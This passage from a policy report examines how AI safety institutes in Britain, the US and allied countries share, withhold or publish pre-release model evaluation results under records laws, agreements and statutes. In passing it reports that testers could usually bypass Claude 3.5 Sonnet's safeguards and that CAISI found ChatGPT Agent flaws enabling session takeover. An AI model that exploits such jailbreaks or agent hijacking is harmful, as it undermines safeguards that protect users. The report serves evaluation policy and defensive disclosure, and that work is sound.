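British officials suspected protectionism. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes fears that only Washington would review frontier models. The White House had already taken more control over who could use these models. In July it was approving the companies' lists of early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere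 in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Butcher, summarising the story, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

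Records law does not appear as a reason in any of these accounts, and it wouldn't explain the events well. The UK Act applied equally to AISI's files before the request and after the reversal. Insisting on US testing first would also be an odd response to a British disclosure risk, because AISI would still end up with results that a journalist could request. The delay might have helped a little, since a result is less sensitive once the model is on sale and the developer has fixed its worst flaws. An anonymous official's explanation may be incomplete, but concern for US security and a wish to control American technology are enough to explain what happened.

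The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models might show whether officials excluded any country from early access because of its records law. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality and nondisclosure, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. The framework is among the 60 pages that the government refused to give Protect Democracy.

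### What the institutes have shared

The best-known joint tests involved models that were already public when the results came out:

| Exercise | Model | How public was it when the results came out? | Did the testers need the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK, November 2024 | Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | On sale for four weeks | Yes, for access before release |
| US and UK, December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | On sale for about two weeks | Yes, for access before release |
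| The Network, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Downloadable since July 2024 | No |
| The Network, June 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Already released | No |
| US and UK, July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Downloadable | No |

The most informative cases are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which both institutes tested before release. For a few weeks, with the developers' agreement, two governments held unpublished findings under different records laws. The institutes then published technical reports that named the models, and not all the findings were flattering. The report on Claude said that testers could usually get round the safeguards built into the version they tried.

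The developers evidently agreed to the testing. Anthropic mentioned the testing when it launched the model, and OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that both institutes were getting early access to a version of o1. The agreements are unpublished, so it is less clear what they said about publication. A company might have had the right to approve the report, or only to comment on a draft.

The Network's exercises required much less trust. In the first, institutes tested Llama's general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Singapore led the second, which tested two models in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, used public benchmarks to test AI agents, and the institutes were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. Competitors would have learned very little from a forced release of these files.

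The AI Security Institute (AISI) was already treating public and unreleased models differently before any of these exercises. Its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) gave headline results for models that were already publicly available. AISI had also tested a frontier model before its release, but gave no results for it and promised to share more in due course.

Developers have sometimes published a partner government's findings themselves after fixing the problem. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Disclosing the flaws in July would have been dangerous, but by the time OpenAI published them, they were good publicity.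 NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents the same work as part of CAISI's task of protecting businesses from AI security risks.

All this shows that developers will accept sharing between two close allies, followed by publication. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react if a confidential result on an unreleased model went to all ten members of the Network, where each additional recipient would add to the risk of disclosure.

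### Reading a result without keeping it

An institute could let its partner read a file on a secure server instead of sending a copy. A records law covers only what a public body holds, so this can prevent people from obtaining the file itself through a request to the partner.

American case law partly supports the idea. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), requesters wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study by private researchers. The government had a right to obtain the data but hadn't exercised it, so the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. By that reasoning, CAISI wouldn't hold a British file merely because it had permission to look at it. But in *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the D.C. Circuit treated data tapes held by a contractor as agency records because the agency controlled them so closely. A requester would cite *Burka*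 if CAISI could direct what happened to the file on the server.

The UK Freedom of Information Act covers only recorded information, so it doesn't cover what an AISI official remembers from reading the file. It does cover anything the official writes down, including an email to a colleague that summarises the main scores. An institute that reads a report in order to act on it will almost always create some record of this kind. Regulation 1049/2001 would work in much the same way for the AI Office.

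View-only access also limits what the partner can check, because a scientist who can only scroll through 5,000 transcripts can't easily rescore them or look for patterns. Software like OpenMined's, which CAISI has agreed to use for evaluations, could let the partner run its own analysis without receiving the underlying data, though the partner would still hold the output.

Supervised reading rooms do not prevent leaks. During negotiations over a transatlantic trade agreement, politicians could read confidential drafts only under supervision and could not take copies. In May 2016, Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the drafts. It did not reveal its source, so the pages may not have come from a reading room.

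If CAISI lets AISI read a report on an American server, CAISI still holds the file, so a requester can ask CAISI for it under FOIA. FOIA gives CAISI's own findings little protection.

### Summaries, anonymous scores and shared tests

An institute could share fewer secrets by sending a page of conclusions and keeping the logs, which would remove most of item C and the dangerous parts of item D. The partner would then have to trust the sender's judgement, because a summary rarely shows how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked for the 2024 draft rule to require more, so that the government would get a more valid picture of red-teaming results. Reporting that the group considered too limited for a regulator could also be too limited for a foreign institute deciding whether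 to warn its own power companies.

Removing the developer's name works better for old models than for new ones. In May 2024 AISI published scores for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, which made it harder for a competitor to use a bad score in a sales pitch. But developers publish their own scores on many standard tests. If an anonymous table shows "Model Red" scoring 61 percent on one public test and 48 percent on another, and only one company has announced a model with those two scores, a rival can attribute Red's other scores to that company. The table's date may be enough to identify a model if it is the only major one awaiting release that month.

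The sender can reveal less by reporting ranges, or by stating only whether a model crossed a danger threshold. That could be enough for a partner that only needs to know whether to worry, but not for one that wants to compare testing methods.

An institute can also share its test instead of its result. AISI has released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use, so partners can run similar evaluations without exchanging confidential results. But each institute then produces its own findings, which don't get the protection that Canada and Australia give to information that a foreign government shares in confidence. Each institute also needs access to the model, and a developer that is nervous about testing by two governments is unlikely to welcome testing by many more.

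### What an agreement can and can't promise

Developers can ask the institute to agree to mark confidential passages, notify them of any disclosure request, and get their consent before sending a result abroad. The consent requirement may be the most valuable, because a copy sent abroad becomes subject to foreign law.

None of these terms overrides a records law. The D.C. Circuit warned in 1982 that agencies would undermine FOIA if they could exempt documents simply by promising confidentiality. Such a promise can help show that a company's information is confidential, but it doesn't bring CAISI's own scores within Exemption 4.

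Developers can weaken their case for secrecy by marking every page "confidential". Judges and regulators look at the content rather than the label, and officials who see the label on a meeting agenda have less reason to believe it on a list of unfixed flaws. The institute can more easily defend withholding material when a developer marks only a few paragraphs and explains how a rival would use each of them.

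A clause requiring the recipient to delete the file after a set period, such as 90 days, would reduce the risk from both information requests and hackers. But US agencies can destroy federal records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, so CAISI may be unable to accept the date a developer proposes. In Britain, it is an offence for an official to destroy a record to stop a requester from getting information they are entitled to. AISI should therefore set the deletion date before anyone asks for the file, and suspend deletion if a request arrives.

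A developer may also learn little from the agreements about foreign recipients of its evaluation results. NIST says CAISI's May 2026 agreements support information-sharing and that evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts. Its announcement doesn't mention sharing results with other countries. A developer that wants a say over copies sent to Britain or Canada would be wise to have that written into the agreement.

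### Exclusions written into law

A legislature can exempt records from public disclosure laws, which a contract can't do. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, along with developers' assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Instead, from 2027 the office must publish a yearly report of combined incident data with names removed.

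SB 53 would do little to protect the specimen file. Its exemption covers reports made under the law, and most of item B isn't an incident report. The exemption also applies only to California's copies. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but a federal agency would then need its own grounds under FOIA to withhold them.

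Britain has gone further. When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 to fund ambitious research, it left the whole agency off the list of public authorities covered by the UK's Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organisation that needed to move quickly. Critics replied that DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer FOIA requests. The UK Act still covers government departments, so someone can ask a department for papers that ARIA sent it.

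AISI would be harder to exclude because it is part of a department on the list. The government could turn it into a separate body and leave that body off the list, or Parliament could exempt AI test results. A partial exclusion would have a precedent, since the UK Act already excludes information the BBC holds for journalism, art or literature. A full exclusion would protect all five items of the specimen file, including findings that were merely embarrassing. The Information Commissioner and the tribunal could not order disclosure, though an employee could still leak the file.

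Congress could protect AI evaluations by passing a statute that cites Exemption 3. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 similarly exempts the reports that companies must file after serious cyberattacks. An AI bill that copied this wording would mainly protect what developers submit, which Exemption 4 already covers fairly well. It would help more with international sharing if it also covered reports from foreign institutes and the government's own results, which American law protects less well.

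Such a law would apply only to American copies. Protecting a report everywhere would require each recipient's legislature to pass its own law, and some would refuse.

### The case for openness

Advocates of access argue that secret testing protects governments and developers from scrutiny as much as it protects the public from hackers. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) makes this case in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit that covers technology policy, describes what reporters can't do while the White House's review framework stays secret.

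Journalists who can't see the framework can't check officials' statements against its text or tell readers which companies are taking part and why. If a company refuses to answer a question because the framework is confidential, they can't verify that claim. The participating companies know what the framework contains. Hendrix writes that Tech Policy Press has covered classified programmes before, but never unclassified public rules whose details only a few private parties could see.

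Hendrix also sees a risk of corruption, because officials are making secret decisions that affect extremely wealthy companies. He says journalists have no way to find out whether anyone has received favours, though he doesn't claim that anyone has. The concern is more than theoretical because the White House controls who gets new models early.

The declaration quotes Merve Hickok, who wrote in Tech Policy Press that participating companies would presumably learn how their own models scored while the public would not. Many of the people who protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks would not learn the scores either. Secrecy can therefore weaken security, because it keeps results not only from attackers but also from defenders who could have used them to prepare.

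Hendrix's strongest points are about rules rather than test results. An attacker would learn little about how to misuse a model from the published framework, but might learn a great deal from the transcript of a successful attack. A government could accept nearly everything in the declaration and still refuse to release items C and D.

It would find item B harder to refuse. Jake Taylor, who according to Hendrix was responsible for setting up CAISI, argues for public, standardised testing tools and thinks trusted, independent standards are worth the risk that adversaries will learn from them. The institutes' main objection is that a published test stops working once developers train on it. They could partly avoid this by publishing the method and a few sample questions and keeping the rest secret.

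Another objection is that openness could end voluntary testing. Developers may stop providing models if they expect every bad score to come out, and AISI can't make them continue. The public would then know less than before. But OpenAI gave AISI a new model about a month after AISI had publicly named the company, so at least one developer will tolerate some unwelcome publicity. The objection also doesn't justify secrecy at the AI Office, which can demand access.

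Delayed publication could satisfy both sides, though Hendrix rejects delay for news reporting. By the time records arrive, Congress may have voted and the model may have been on sale for months. That is a fair criticism of FOIA. Adam Marshall reports in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that even simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days. The criticism is less convincing against planned publication, since the 2024 joint reports came out within a month of each model's release and AISI published its incident report eight days after discovering the problem.

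Partial publication has a different weakness because officials choose which results to release. All five evaluations that CAISI has issued under its own name concern Chinese models, though it has tested many American ones. Each report may be accurate, but together they give a lopsided picture. A records law lets people outside government request results that officials chose not to publish, and excluding AI testing from the law would remove that check.

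Institutes and developers could reduce this problem by agreeing before a test on what they will publish and when. For example, they might publish the headline scores on the day the model is released and describe each weakness 30 days after the developer fixes it. Neither side could then withhold a result because it disliked the score, and later requests for the file would mostly cover logs and correspondence. The government would also need a way to warn the public if the developer never fixed a weakness. AISI would have to persuade developers to sign, and some might prefer not to be tested. The AI Office could require the test, but Article 78 of the AI Act limits how much of the result it could publish.
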